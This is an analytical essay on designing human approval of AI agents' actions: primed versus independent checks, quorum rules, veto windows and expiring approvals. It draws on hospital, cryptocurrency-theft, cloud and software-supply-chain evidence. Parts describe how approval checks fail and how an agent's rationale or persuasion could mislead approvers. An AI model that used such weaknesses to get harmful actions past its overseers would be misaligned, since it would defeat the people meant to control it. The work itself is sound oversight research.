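Primed checks are also the norm on the ward. In a children's hospital in Sydney, researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 got one. Another 3,296 got a primed check, and 231 got an incomplete check or none. Counting departures from hospital procedure as errors, nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. The difference was still not significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients, nurses and conditions. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*,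 a systematic review, uses these results to argue that non-independent checks tend to confirm what the first nurse expects.

The Sydney study included too few independent checks to analyze, so it can't show that they would have worked better. Its unchecked group was also small, and nurses were not assigned to it at random. Where double-checking was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for doses they didn't. Checks may work better when nurses think they are worth doing, or nurses may have checked at quieter times. They were more likely to do an optional check when they weren't also doing another task.

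A recent randomized trial gives better evidence on independent checks. In 41 two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals prepared drugs with errors planted among them. Each pair worked both with one nurse checking and with two checking independently.

| Nurses | Errors caught with one nurse checking | Errors caught with two checking independently |
|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 66.3% | 77.7% |
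| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The independent check helped overall, but the benefit came from the experienced nurses. The drop among newer nurses could be due to chance. The researchers also found signs of social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share the task. Newer nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The second check added about five minutes to each set of drugs.

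The trial compared independent double-checks with single checks, not with primed double-checks. It therefore supports having two independent checkers, but it can't show how much of the benefit would be lost if the second check were primed. The nurses also knew they were in a simulation, where hiding answers from each other is easier than on a busy ward.

A smaller simulation suggests that the type of error matters. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), Douglass, Elder and Watson assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checks. According to ISMP's summary, the double check raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of a dose wrong for the patient's weight only from 9% to 33%. Nurses can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but they need to do a calculation to spot a wrong dose. A second approver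 may similarly be more likely to catch a mistake if the screen shows that every backup would be deleted than if they have to work that out from a command.

Specific prompts can help. ISMP describes another simulation in which the second nurse used a checklist to look for mix-ups between patients. Nurses caught 80% of these mix-ups when the checklist included a prompt to verify the patient's identifiers, and 15% when it didn't. A brief that asks the approver to confirm the date of the newest backup might work better than one with a box marked "reviewed".

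Overall, the hospital research is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that double-checks reduce errors or harm. Of three good-quality studies, one found fewer errors with double-checks, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* gives a more favorable account of the same research, counting two good-quality studies in support of double-checking, including the one by Douglass and colleagues.

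Ending mandatory double-checks may do little harm. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes a hospital evaluation that followed 4,417 children for 40 months after mandatory double-checks for high-risk drugs ended. Errors, deaths and length of stay didn't increase. If the checks had been mostly primed, as in Sydney, ending them may have removed very little protection.

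*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, helps explain why such checks lose their value. It describes primed checking as "performative at best", a way to get two signatures when staff and time were short. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. Developers who have approved the same harmless command a hundred times may well feel the same about a required second approval.

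ACEP Now reports a randomized trial in which systematic cross-checking between emergency physicians reduced medical errors. Emergency patients often see only one physician, who must decide quickly with incomplete information, so a second opinion may help more than a repeated check of a familiar drug.

The hospital evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that two people should judge an AI agent's action separately rather than have one brief the other. A brief primes the approver, because the reader's work shapes what the approver looks for. A good brief can be less harmful than hearing "this is 5 units of insulin", because it presents evidence rather than an answer. But the approver should still look up at least one decisive fact themselves. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices also warns against using independent checks everywhere, because staff who lack time do them badly.

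### What would settle the question for AI agents

The closest test with agents used AI models in both roles. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes a system for changing live databases. One model investigates and proposes a change, a conventional program tries it on a copy of the database, and a second model reviews the proposal and the test results. Only the program can alter the live database.

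PostgresAI replayed changes that models had made when acting alone. The trial runs and the reviewing model together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others. The company sells database tools, and it tested the system on cases it had already collected, so performance on new ones may be worse. The combined result also doesn't show how much the reviewing model added to the trial runs.

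Two of its failures are relevant to human approvers who rely on a brief. One reviewing model approved a change that could lock up a database table, because the test had run quickly on a compact version of the table, a result that was accurate but unrepresentative. Another model overreacted to noisy measurements and blocked almost everything. An approver who receives facts without their context could make either mistake.

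An experiment with people would need to separate the value of keeping the agent's argument from the approver from the value of simply adding a second person. It could randomly assign participants to five designs:

- one approver who reads the rationale
- one approver who sees only the action and facts recorded by software
- two approvers who both read the rationale and must both agree
- a reader who writes a brief for an approver
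- a reader and an approver who judge separately and must both agree

Each session might contain 60 proposals, three of them harmful. One could go beyond the request, another rest on an honest mistake, and the third follow planted instructions, with the agent defending all three when questioned. Some requesters could earn a bonus for finishing quickly, to test whether their pressure reaches the approver. The researchers would measure how often approvers allowed harmful actions, how often they refused safe ones, and the total working time. They would also check each brief for the decisive fact, to see whether harmful actions got through because the reader left it out or the approver overlooked it.

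Suppose one design lets through 40% of harmful proposals and another 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 150 decisions on harmful proposals per design. At three per session, that means 50 individuals or pairs per design and 400 people in all. They would need more if people who miss one harmful proposal tend to miss others. Detecting a difference between 25% and 20% would take almost 1,100 such decisions per design.

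Withholding the rationale from one approver would be worth the trouble if separate judgments let through fewer harmful actions than two approvers who had both read it. If the two designs did equally well, the benefit would come from having a second person, and organizations could use whichever was quicker. If one approver with good facts did as well as any pair, most organizations would do better to use the second person's time to improve those facts.

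## When do several approvers catch more than one?

A second approver helps only with the harmful actions that the first would approve and the second would refuse. If both people make the same mistakes, requiring two approvals only adds delay. Some quorum rules let through more harmful actions than a single approver would.

### What a second approval is worth

Suppose an action runs only if two people both approve it, and each wrongly approves a harmful action with probability *m*. If their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely, both approve with probability *m* times *m*. If the errors are related, the formula needs another term:

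*chance that both approve = m² + c · m(1 − m)*

The extra term is there because the chance that two events both happen is the product of their separate chances plus their covariance, which measures how much they tend to happen together. For two people with the same error rate, *m*, the covariance is *m*(1 − *m*) times *c*, the correlation between their errors. The formula reduces to *m²* when *c* is 0. When *c* is 1, the two people always err on the same cases, so the formula gives *m*, the error rate of one person.

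The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Two such testers with independent errors would both approve 74.6% of them. An organization would have to require approval from 16 such testers for each action to get the rate below 10%.

A second approver helps much more when the approvers are better informed. In the four-interface experiment, people using the combined-effect screen approved 24.2% of harmful requests. Two such people would both approve 5.9% of these requests if their errors were independent, or 15.0% if *c* were 0.5.

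All these figures are illustrations, and the value of 0.5 is invented. They assume that everyone has the same error rate and that nobody relaxes because a colleague is also checking, though some of the nurses in the previous section seemed to do so.

### What a second approval costs

People using the combined-effect screen also refused 14.2% of harmless requests. If two people must both approve a request and their errors are independent, the wrongful refusal rate rises to 26.4%.

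Suppose again that one proposal in a thousand is harmful and that a needless refusal wastes two minutes. For every thousand proposals, the second approver would prevent about 0.18 harmful approvals, cause 122 more needless refusals and spend about nine hours reading. Preventing one harmful action this way would take roughly 72 hours of work, compared with about 22 if a lone approver used the combined-effect screen instead of the conventional prompt. An organization that still shows its approvers a one-line description would do better to improve what it shows them before adding a second approver.

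A second approver prevents less harm for the time spent when the two approvers tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 on both harmful and harmless proposals, the second person prevents half as many harmful actions and causes half as many needless refusals as they would if the errors were independent, but still has just as much to read. The time needed to prevent one harmful action rises to about 123 hours.

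If the second person reviewed only what the first had approved, they would have only about a seventh less to read, and they would know that a colleague had already said yes, as in the primed checks on hospital wards.

### Why the rule matters as much as the headcount

Under a *k*-of-*n* quorum, a harmful action runs if at least *k* of the *n* approvers make a mistake. If all *n* are asked and their errors are independent, the chance of this is

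*the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) · mʲ · (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ʲ*

where *C*(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. The table applies the formula to approvers who wrongly approve 24.2% of harmful proposals and wrongly refuse 14.2% of harmless ones. Again, the results are illustrative.

| Approvals needed | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 24.2% | 14.2% |
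| 2 of 2 | 5.9% | 26.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 14.7% | 5.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.4% | 15.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.1% | 53.5% |

A 2-of-5 quorum lets through more harmful actions than a single approver, because mistaken approvals from any two of the five people are enough. The result is the same if the requester asks the five one at a time and stops after two approvals. If the requester must name two people in advance and accept their answer, the share of harmful actions approved falls to 5.9%, the same as under a 2-of-2 rule. A policy that requires only "two approvals" doesn't specify how the approvers are chosen.

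A 3-of-5 quorum approves fewer harmful proposals and rejects fewer harmless ones than a single approver does, provided each person is right more often than wrong about both kinds. If each person is usually wrong about one kind, a majority vote is wrong about it even more often. Five of Anthropic's testers voting by majority would approve about 98% of the dangerous commands, compared with 86% for one tester. If all five had to agree, they would still approve 48%.

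The 4-of-5 quorum looks best because it refuses about as many harmless proposals as one approver and lets through only 1.4% of harmful ones. But it takes five people's time, and the 1.4% figure depends heavily on the approvers making their errors independently.

It also matters who gets a vote. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This works well for many kinds of decision, as described below. But if the AI system is the agent that proposed the action, its proposal is in effect a yes vote. A 2-of-3 rule then needs only one of the two people to approve, even if the other refuses, and with the error rates above, 42.5% of harmful actions would run. An agent's proposal therefore shouldn't count towards the quorum, although the verdict of a separate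 automated check might.

### Why people make the same mistakes

Two approvers who never speak can still make the same errors, because some harmful actions are harder to recognize than others. Suppose half of all harmful proposals are obvious and each approver misses 4.2% of them, while the other half are subtle and each approver misses 44.2%. Each approver still misses 24.2% overall. But even judging independently, the two would miss the same 9.9% of harmful proposals, rather than the 5.9% expected if all were equally hard to recognize.

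Berger and colleagues examined how strong this effect can be. They used more than 41,000 human judgments from 10 existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again. They recombined these judgments to compare their tie-breaking rule with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI system's advice and then decides.

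The tie-breaking rule was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The AI system was right 77% of the time, and nearly all of the advantage came from those cases. When the first person disagreed with a correct AI system, the tie-breaker sided with the system 71% of the time, while people who received correct advice that contradicted their own judgment adopted it 34% of the time.

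When the AI system was wrong, the tie-breaking rule was about 12 points less accurate than individuals advised by the system. Tie-breakers rejected the system's wrong answer in only 47% of cases, even though the first person had already seen that it was wrong. Advised individuals who started with the right answer kept it 80% of the time. The cases the system got wrong tended to be hard for everyone, so the tie-breaker often made the same mistake as the system.

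The rule probably still works well for a doctor choosing between two diagnoses, because correct advice is much more common than incorrect advice. But an approver of agent actions has to catch the rare wrong proposal, so it is safer to let a refusal stand until someone produces a new fact than to ask another person to vote.

Medicine has a related practice called double reading, in which two radiologists interpret the same scan. Four of the 10 datasets are medical, two on skin lesions and two on lesions found during colonoscopy, and the same pattern appeared in all of them. Likewise, a second reader would probably help more with a lesion the first missed by rushing than with one that is hard for anyone to see.

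The choice of the second person also made a large difference. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, weaker performers did 17 points better with a strong performer as tie-breaker than with AI advice. With a weak tie-breaker, they did about one point worse than with AI advice. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tie-breakers, who would be needed only when the first person and the AI system disagreed. That happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

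Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate of how much a person's errors overlap with a machine's when they review agent actions. The testers and the automated check missed the same 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If their errors had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about 100, so the correlation was only about 0.09. The testers still added almost nothing because they caught so few dangerous commands. To help, a second reviewer has to be accurate as well as make different errors from the first.

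### When approvers share the same advice

Approvers may also err together because they all received the same advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on teams of people who played question-answering games with two AI models as advisers. Teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time, but this rose above 10% when both models gave the same wrong answer. When one model confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team rejected the other model's correct advice 64.5% of the time.

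People treat agreement between models as evidence, which is sensible if the models err on different cases but dangerous if they err on the same ones. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions with advice from one, three or five AI systems. On two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with three advisers than with one, improving from about 71% to 74% and from 64% to 68%. With five advisers, they did not do clearly better than with one on either of those tasks. Showing an approver several AI opinions could help a little, but the approver might reasonably discount them if they came from copies of the same model.

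Groups don't seem to be immune to bad AI advice either. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals using an AI system to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups' decisions were fairer, in that their accuracy differed less between groups of defendants. The groups were also more willing to credit the AI system when they decided correctly. Their later paper, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, notes that groups do not always use AI assistance appropriately.

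Letting an approver call in a colleague when unsure takes less staff time than a standing quorum. Lu, Wang and Yin (2023), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found that people who could choose when to ask for a peer's opinion sometimes relied less on wrong AI advice, without becoming more likely to reject correct advice. But an approver who has no doubts about the backup deletion won't ask anyone, so this approach depends on people knowing when they need help.

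### The Bybit theft

The most expensive known failure of a quorum happened on 21 February 2025, when thieves took more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. At least three authorized signers had to approve any transfer out of the wallet. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the signers believed they were approving a routine internal transfer. The request they approved actually gave the thieves control of the wallet.

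Every signer relied on a web page that misrepresented the request they were reviewing. As far as Rivas and colleagues can reconstruct, the page showed the transfer Bybit had intended. Ten signers relying on the same page would probably have approved the request too.

The signers also had a hardware device that could have separately shown them what they were signing. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, relays an investigator's account that they approved the request without checking its full details on the device. But more care might not have been enough. Rivas and colleagues show that the genuine and altered requests would have looked much alike in a typical wallet, with the important part in a form that people can't easily read. Even the most suspicious detail had a legitimate precedent, because Bybit had signed a similar request a month earlier.

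Bybit's signers lacked a check that didn't depend on the web page. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* concludes that they probably relied on a single display, and recommends confirming each request with a separate program on a separate secure computer. Trail of Bits inferred this from outside Bybit and warns that some details may be wrong. Rivas and colleagues suggest another safeguard, an internal service that checks each signed request against fixed policies before it takes effect. Because the service reads the request itself, it can catch a malicious one even when the web page shows a normal transfer.

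The correlation formula can describe two people, but a false display affects any number of them at once. Let *s* be the share of harmful proposals that fool every approver, and *h* the chance that one approver misses any other harmful proposal. If *k* approvers must all agree, the unsafe approval rate is

*u = s + (1 − s) · hᵏ*

Suppose *s* is 10% and *h* is about 15.8%, so that one approver still misses 24.2% overall. Two approvers would miss 12.2%, and five would miss 10.0%. Adding more approvers cannot bring the rate below 10%, because that share of cases deceives all of them.

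Three approvers could all miss the same problem with an agent's action if they relied on one faulty summary or dashboard. It would be better to give them different checks. If an engineer's request led an agent to propose deleting files, one approver could compare the deletion with the request, another could look at the list of files on a separate system, and the third could try to restore a file from the newest backup. Even if only the third found a problem, that would be enough to prevent the deletion, provided the rule lets any one approver stop it.

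### Should approvers discuss the case?

Voting keeps people's judgments separate. If they discuss the decision instead, they can share what they know, but one person's mistake can also spread to the others. Carro and colleagues tested both voting and discussion, but their panels judged AI debates rather than an agent's actions.

The researchers tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and counting each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Voting seems to have added little to the gain from reading the debate, because individual judges, pooled from the debate and discussion experiments, were right 61.3% of the time afterwards. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy should be right about 67% of the time, but with only 72 groups, the gap between 62.5%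 and 67% could easily be chance.

Giving more weight to confident judges raised the result to 65.3%, a gain of two groups. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or higher out of 100 were right 74% of the time. An approval system could ask approvers how sure they are and treat a hesitant yes as a reason to investigate. But a persuasive agent could undermine that, because people who had heard from a single AI consultant became much more confident without becoming more accurate.

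In the discussion test, 127 people recorded their own answers after a debate, then talked for three to ten minutes in online rooms of two to four people. The share with the right answer was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it.

Discussion might help approvers more than it helped these judges, who had all read the same debate and had little new to tell each other. If one approver knows that the nightly backups have been failing, telling the others could change the decision. The result still supports having people record their judgments before they talk, so that any changed vote is visible afterwards.

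Panels of copies of one AI model did worse. Carro and colleagues used three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some to start from a true belief and others from a false one. In panels of three, copies that held the minority view after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for copies in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

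Without a consensus requirement, minority copies with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer adopted the right one only 17.7% of the time. Requiring a consensus lowered the accuracy of the panels' decisions from 49.0% to 44.0%. Going from three copies to seven didn't reliably help under any of the rules.

In seven-member panels of different models, by contrast, models in the minority corrected a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and abandoned a right one 11.1% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given these models different personas, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or personas made the difference. The results are at least a reason not to count several copies of one model as several opinions in an automated check on agents.

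### What European law requires of two people

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule that applies only to remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in camera footage to a database. Under Article 14(5), as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organization using such a system may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

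The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are among the settings where a false match could do the most damage, so the exception may matter a great deal.

The rule does not apply until 2 December 2027, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. Systems already in use before then fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

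Article 14(5) sets a 2-of-2 quorum, which accepts more missed matches in exchange for fewer people being wrongly identified. How much this protects people depends on how independent the two checks are. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both checkers to come from the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. The operator may already believe the match, which leaves only one person with a fresh view. Both people also compare the same two faces, and the false matches that reach them will often involve people who look alike.

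Article 14(5) does not require two people to approve an AI agent's deletions or payments. The rest of Article 14 requires only that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which includes staying aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output.

### A quorum in the cloud

Some cloud providers already let customers require several approvals for a few sensitive operations. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its version Multi-party approval. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a person or program that attempts a protected operation opens a 24-hour approval session. The operation waits until enough members of a named team approve it, and a failure to respond counts as a rejection.

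An AWS approval team must have at least three members, and at least two must approve. AWS's *Create an approval team* recommends setting the threshold below the size of the team, which helps when some approvers don't respond. Suppose each of five approvers has an 80% chance of responding in time and otherwise behaves as in the table above. A 3-of-5 quorum would then fail to approve 18% of harmless requests, up from 2% when everyone responds. Requiring all five approvals would raise the failure rate to 85%.

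According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, approvers see who made the request, which operation it concerns, when and from which account it came, and any comments from the requester. In a team of five with a threshold of three, the operation runs automatically on the third approval, even if the other two members have rejected it or are still reading the request. An agent that submitted the request could use the comments to give the whole team its rationale, which would give them all the same reason to err.

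The service protects its own rules better than many approval systems do. Once a team is active, an administrator can't change its members or threshold, or delete it, without the team's approval. But until February 2026, an administrator of the login system could reset several approvers' credentials and vote in their names, so one person could fill a whole quorum. AWS closed that route by emailing each approver a six-digit code that they must enter to vote (AWS, 2026). As at Bybit, several approvals had depended on one thing that a single party could control.

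Quorums also need upkeep, because people change jobs or stop reading approval emails. AWS classes approvers as inactive after they fail to respond in two or more sessions. It introduced test requests to find these people (*Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026) and recommends sending one every 90 days. The tests show whether approvers respond, but a company would have to plant errors in requests to learn whether approvers notice harmful ones.

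AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* advises against using the service for operations that must run immediately or when the risk doesn't justify the overhead. The service covers only a short list of operations, including gaining access to specially isolated backups and importing the root certificates that a payment system's encryption keys depend on. Deleting ordinary backups, as in the engineer's case, is not on the list.

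Microsoft's Azure cloud does cover that case, with a second administrator instead of a larger quorum. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* explains that one administrator runs the backups and another, who owns a separate "Resource Guard", must approve critical changes. *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* lists stopping backups and deleting their data among the operations the guard can protect, but a company can leave these out when it sets up the guard. Only a few operations, including removing the guard itself, are always protected.

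## What does a delay before execution achieve?

A delay gives people other than the approvers a chance to cancel a harmful action before it runs. It achieves nothing if nobody looks at the action during the wait. How much it helps often depends more on who is watching and how fast they notice a problem than on how long the delay is.

### How a veto window works

Suppose the engineer's company uses a 24-hour veto window, and an approver has agreed to the backup deletion. The process might go like this:

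1. The software puts the exact command in a queue and starts a 24-hour clock.
2. It tells named people who took no part in the approval, such as the owner of the customer database, which files the command will delete and when.
3. Any of them can cancel the deletion before the clock runs out.
4. When the window ends, the software checks that the approval is still valid. If so, the command runs. If not, it expires.

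A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that manages money and software through votes recorded on a blockchain. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that members vote mainly on a written description of a proposal, and that few of them can read the code that eventually runs. After a successful vote, many DAOs hold the code in a queue for a fixed time, called a timelock, which gives people a last chance to inspect it.

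A delay before execution gives people a last chance to intervene, which matters more when the vote rests on fewer people than it seems to. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev et al., 2026) examined delegates, who vote on behalf of other members. In about two-thirds of the 38 DAOs where delegates held enough votes to reach the quorum, the largest delegate could reach it alone.

In a veto window, unlike in the AWS quorum, an action runs if nobody objects. This keeps harmless work from stalling when people are away, but it also lets harmful work proceed. For its most dangerous actions, a company could reverse the default, so that an action expires unless someone who wasn't involved in approving it reviews and confirms it.

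### Why one person can stop what several must approve

A mistaken cancellation usually does much less harm than a mistaken approval. If the database owner wrongly cancels the deletion, the old files stay on the disk for another day and the engineer can ask again. If everyone wrongly lets it through, the company loses its backups. So it often makes sense to require several people to start an action but only one to stop it.

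Relay's *security council*, a documentation page for a cryptocurrency payment system, describes a council whose members can each suspend an account's right to withdraw funds. Restoring that right takes a formal governance decision after an investigation, and some other changes need a quorum.

It is also safer to give someone the power to stop actions if they can't use it to start any. ENS's *security council* describes a council at this blockchain naming service that can block an approved proposal in an emergency, for example if voters passed it with malicious intent, but can't propose or amend anything. ENS also let anyone revoke the council's power after two years. Someone who took over such a council could obstruct the organization but couldn't use the veto to pay themselves.

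A hostile canceller could still do damage by blocking the change that would remove them. False alarms also add up. If each of five watchers wrongly cancels 2% of harmless actions, and they err independently, together they cancel almost 10%. A company could reduce both problems by requiring a written reason for each cancellation and letting a larger group overrule it.

### How much a delay stops

Let *q* be the chance that an independent watcher would ever notice the harm, and suppose noticing takes 1/*r* hours on average. If the watcher is equally likely to notice at any moment, the share of harmful actions that a window of *T* hours stops is

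*q · (1 − e^(−rT))*

The part in brackets is the share of eventual discoveries that come in time. The table uses invented values for *q* and the average time to notice.

| Window | 60% ever noticed, 12 hours on average | 60% ever noticed, 3 hours on average | 90% ever noticed, 12 hours on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| 12 hours | 38% | 59% | 57% |
| 24 hours | 52% | 60% | 78% |
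| 48 hours | 59% | 60% | 88% |
| 1 week | 60% | 60% | 90% |

In the first column, the second day adds about seven percentage points and the next five days add one. If the average time to notice falls from 12 hours to three, a 12-hour window works as well as a 48-hour window did before. Once the window is a day long, the company gains far more from better watchers than from more time, though no window, however long, stops anything if *q* is zero.

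The relevant *q* is how often watchers would notice a harmful action that the approvers missed. Such actions are probably harder to spot than average. With the combined-effect screen already in place, a 24-hour window would cut the unsafe approval rate from 24.2% to 11.6% if watchers eventually noticed 60% of these actions.

The model also depends on people watching around the clock. A 48-hour window that opens at six on Friday evening closes at six on Sunday evening, possibly before anyone has read the notice. An attacker who can choose when the window opens will choose Friday evening. Counting the window in working hours fixes this but makes the wait longer.

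*q* also changes as the queue grows. If the database owner gets thirty notices a day, they will probably skim them and trust that the approver has checked.

Making something public doesn't ensure that anyone examines it. Cai and colleagues analyzed more than 10,000 proposals that DAOs had carried out and found 69 with clear malicious intent that nobody had previously reported, even though anyone could have compared the descriptions with the code. Not all of these DAOs had a delay, so the 69 aren't all failures of a veto window.

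Software can do some of this comparing. Cai and colleagues' program simulates a proposal before it runs and, for each thing the code does, looks for a passage in the description that justifies it. In tests it found 98.3% of the mismatches, and 81.7% of its warnings were correct. A program like this could warn watchers within minutes of an action entering the queue, which would raise *q* and shorten the time to notice.

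### The Drift theft

The lack of a delay helped thieves take about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 1 April 2026. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could authorize an administrative change, which then took effect immediately. The thieves had misled members into approving a transfer of control in advance. Once they used those approvals to take control, they made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

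Drift had no delay, and it also accepted old approvals. A signed transaction on Solana, the blockchain Drift uses, normally expires after about 90 seconds (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the Drift Exploit*), but these approvals used a feature that keeps a signature valid indefinitely. The signers couldn't simply withdraw them, because only whoever controlled the associated account could void them.

Accounts differ on how old the approvals were. Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, relays a report that the council had approved the transactions weeks ahead. But BlockSec writes that a change in the council's membership on 27 March invalidated the earlier approvals, and that the thieves had enough new ones by 30 March. On that account, the approvals they used were at most five days old, which is still thousands of times the usual limit.

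It is also unclear whether Drift ever had a delay. Choudhury writes that the reorganization of 27 March removed one, "typically 24 to 72 hours", but that wording could describe common practice rather than Drift's own setting. Blockaid and Hypernative, two security companies, agree that the new council had a delay of zero seconds, but their accounts of the change give no earlier figure. The safest conclusion is that Drift had no delay from about 27 March, five days before the theft.

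A delay might not have prevented the Drift theft. *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) recommends a delay of at least 48 hours for changes of this kind. Drift warned its users about two hours after the theft began, which would have been quick enough with a 48-hour window. But people were reacting to missing money, and a change of administrator waiting in a queue is much easier to overlook. The thieves' preparations had already been visible on a public blockchain for more than a week, and nobody stopped them.

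c4lvin also points out that no real-time alert went off. A delay together with a message to all five council members, naming the proposed new administrator, would have had a much better chance than a delay alone. A separate delay on raising withdrawal limits would have given Drift another opportunity, because the thieves lifted those limits before emptying the vaults.

### When an approval should expire

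A veto window creates a smaller version of Drift's problem, because the facts may change during the added time between approval and execution. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested this with AI agents that make blockchain transactions. In 50 harmful scenarios, conditions changed after the agent's software checked the transaction but before the transaction ran. A check that only simulated the transaction beforehand missed all 50, even though each simulation was accurate at the time.

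When the software also enforced limits during execution, the attacker gained nothing in any of the 50 cases. In 30 of them, the outcome fell below a minimum set in advance, so the whole transaction failed. In another ten, the agent's wallet sent exactly the intended amount but the recipient got only 10% to 70% of it, a shortfall that only a check on the amount received caught.

When an action is delayed, its approval needs to specify the conditions for carrying it out as well as the exact action. If deleting a backup depends on having a newer one, the software should check for the newer backup both when the approver agrees and when the delay ends.

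A delayed approval needs a latest execution time as well as an earliest one. It might permit a deletion only between 24 and 36 hours after it was given. The wait gives watchers time to object, and the deadline prevents the agent from acting on an approval based on outdated knowledge. Approvers should be able to withdraw their approval at any point before execution, and a change in who may approve should cancel any pending approvals.

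### What waiting periods for new software show

The best data on delays come from software packages, the components that developers use in their programs. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot propose updates when a new version appears. If an attacker has taken over a package, these tools can spread the malicious version before anyone has examined it. Many developers now set the tools to wait a few days before proposing a new version, a delay they call a cooldown.

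Delay would have stopped most of the attacks that people have reviewed. The software engineer William Woodruff examined ten in November 2025, and *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight had a window of opportunity shorter than a week, so a one-week delay would have stopped them. By Woodruff's count, quoted in *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), a 14-day wait would have stopped nine.

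GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a cooldown could have filtered out most of the malicious versions that were online only briefly. GitHub has since made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot (Willison, *dependency-cooldowns*, 14 July 2026).

The March 2026 attack on axios, a widely used package for web requests, illustrates what happens without a delay. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that the first public project to adopt the malicious version did so through the bot Dependabot, five minutes after its release. At least 895 public projects adopted it. Bots proposed 154 of the updates, and 95 of those went into a project's main code, including 50 with no person involved.

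People need time to act on a warning as well as time to notice the problem. In another attack that month, on the package LiteLLM, the first report reached the Python Package Index 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, according to PyPI (2026). Staff then took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to quarantine the package. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the meantime. A veto window has to be long enough for both steps, and whoever notices a problem should be able to cancel the action or know how to reach someone who can.

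The index's wider record suggests that the simple formula underestimates the number of slow cases. PyPI (2025) handled 66% of that year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within 24, counted from the report rather than the upload. If an open report were equally likely to be resolved at any moment, as the formula assumes for noticing, 66% within four hours would imply more than 99% within a day. Some cases evidently take much longer than the rest. An attacker who hides well is likely to be among them, and extending a window from one day to two may not be enough to catch that attacker.

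All these estimates are based on past attackers who had no reason to expect a delay. *on dependency cooldowns* objects that if everyone waited, attackers would adapt, for instance by keeping their code inactive until the wait was over. GitHub says that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors or sabotage by a package's own maintainer. The backdoor in the compression tool xz went undetected for five weeks.

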